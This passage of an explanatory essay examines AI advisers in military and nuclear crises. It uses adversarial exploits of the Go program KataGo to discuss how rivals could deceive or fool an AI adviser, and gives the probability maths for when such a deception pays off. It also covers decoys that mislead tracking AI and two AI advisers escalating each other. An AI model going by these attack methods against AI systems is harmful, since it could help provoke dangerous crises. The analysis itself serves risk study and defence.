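Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face a strategy that none of them would try. The programs that beat people at Stratego also learned by self-play, though with methods meant to make them hard to exploit. Both Go teams suggest that such methods might produce more robust programs, but neither tested this.

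A long winning record would not reveal a weakness of this kind. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the trick before they did. The Marine Corps tournament will give people four months to look for flaws in a wargame AI, which is useful but may not be enough. The organisers should also train programs to attack it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a less demanding method, which searches for situations in which a program blunders without training an attacker. But Geist and Lohn warn that, as with any military system, testers can simulate only the attacks they think of.

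Go is an imperfect comparison because Wang's attacker could train against KataGo without limit, while a real crisis happens once and a government would keep its adviser secret. The attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs it had not trained against.

However, secrecy may not protect an adviser from people who understand the weakness. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the attacker's games, then used the trick without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program run by someone else. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the trick against several leading Go programs. A state might therefore learn how to deceive a rival's adviser by studying its own, if both were trained in similar ways.

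An opponent also has more ways to mislead an adviser in a crisis than in a game of Go. A government can hide forces, make false statements and break agreements, whereas Go players can only place stones or pass, and both sides see every stone.

The Go results suggest that human judgement can still catch some mistakes a superhuman AI makes. People can easily see the ring of stones and teach beginners to avoid it, so an amateur watching KataGo's games could have pointed out the danger. A diplomat might likewise notice an obvious trap that a superhuman adviser had missed, but only if the trap is as easy to see as the ring and the diplomat still checks the advice, which automation bias makes less likely.

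### How reliable would a deception have to be?

Suppose an attack gains a state 1 if it fools the rival's adviser and costs it L if it fails. With a probability q of success, the average result is q − (1 − q)L. This is better than doing nothing only if

q > L/(1 + L).

If failure means nuclear retaliation and the loss is 100 times the possible gain (L = 100), the deception has to work more than 99% of the time to be worth trying. Even the 97% success rate in Go would be too low, with an average loss of about twice the possible gain. For a minor provocation, where the loss from failure is only a tenth of the possible gain, a success rate of about 9% would be enough.

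A sensible opponent is therefore much more likely to try to deceive an adviser about a small move, such as a troop deployment, than about a nuclear first strike. But small deceptions can still start a crisis, and q is only the attacker's estimate, which could be wrong.

### Wrong beliefs about an adviser

Geist and Lohn consider an AI adviser more dangerous when its owner overrates it than when a rival does. For example, a government might send bombers near a rival's coast because its adviser, unbeaten in wargames, predicts only a diplomatic protest. If the rival's leaders mistake the flight for the start of an attack and shoot the bombers down, the government will have started a fight it did not expect.

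A rival may also be too confident that it can fool the adviser. Geist and Lohn imagine an adversary that believes it has found a pattern of missile launches that the other side's AI will classify as safe. It might then launch a first strike, expecting no retaliation. A state that believed its chance of success was 99.5% would attack even if the real chance were 60%.

An opponent can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the AI. Many nuclear powers keep some missiles on mobile launchers so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them all. Suppose one state announces that its AI can track a rival's launchers. RAND's modelling suggests that destroying them would remain difficult, because a launcher can move while the warhead is in flight. With a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three large thermonuclear warheads for a high chance of destroying one launcher. But the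 rival cannot be sure how well the AI works, so it might build more missiles, or use the ones it has before it loses them.

An AI adviser could cause similar fear. A rival that expected next year's version to win every confrontation might press its demands this year, while it still thought it had a chance.

### When both sides have an adviser

Two AI advisers that seem restrained separately can still escalate a crisis together. Suppose each recommends answering any hostile move with one that is 10% more forceful. This would look moderate in a test against a fixed opponent. But if both governments followed the advice, their moves would be more than twice as forceful after eight replies (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). Human advisers can escalate in the same way, but they may notice and stop. A government could design its AI adviser to notice and stop too, but it could not test how the adviser would interact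 with a rival's secret one.

Secrecy about AI advisers also makes signals harder to design. If a government withdraws its ships to show restraint, the rival's leaders may understand the gesture, but their AI adviser might have learned that ships often leave an area before a missile strike. If the government knew this, it could explain the withdrawal in advance. Otherwise it would have to guess how both the leaders and their software would interpret it.

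In the 2023 crisis games by CSIS, whether players knew about their rival's AI made no significant difference to their first response. Most players in both groups combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomatic and economic measures. Those who lacked the information made more diplomatic approaches, but they also wanted to deploy surveillance to find out how the rival used AI, which the rival might misread. Their more aggressive responses came only after the rival's conventional attacks. Because the rival was scripted, the games could not test how two real advisers would affect each other.

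CSIS also warns against attacking a rival's information systems. A state might disable an enemy's sensors or software to win a conventional battle, but the enemy may conclude from the sudden loss that a nuclear attack is coming.

Governments still have good reason to keep their AI advisers secret. The Go attackers learned by playing against their target, and a rival with access to an adviser could practise against it in the same way. But a government could safely say more about which of its AI's warnings people check independently.

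### Could a known weakness make war less likely?

Some of RAND's workshop participants, the Subversionists, thought that AI's vulnerability to deception could help keep the peace. One discussion group, made up mainly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could find and track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed, arguing that most machine learning is inherently open to manipulation, so states could hide their launchers by deceiving the AI.

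A little doubt could prevent a disarming first strike. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker's AI has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 37% chance of finding them all. If decoys cut the chance for each launcher to 95%, the chance of finding all 100 falls to 0.6%, and on average five launchers survive to retaliate. If both sides know this, neither has much reason to strike first or to fear that the other will.

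This is a good argument about AI that finds targets, but the effect is reversed for AI that warns of attacks. A state that thinks it can fool its rival's warning system has more reason to strike, because it may hope to destroy the rival's forces before the rival orders a launch. An AI adviser might combine information from both kinds of system, so a general belief that AI is easy to fool could discourage some attacks and encourage others.

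The attacker also has to know that its own AI is unreliable. A defender could prove this by showing how its decoys work, but the attacker would then train its AI to recognise them. In Go, defending against a known attack was easy, but new attacks kept appearing after each repair. This gives governments a reason to doubt their own systems even if no rival reveals its methods.

States could reduce rivals' temptation to fool an AI warning system by keeping radars and crews that do not depend on it, and forces that could retaliate even after a surprise attack. A rival that deceived the AI would still have to expect retaliation.
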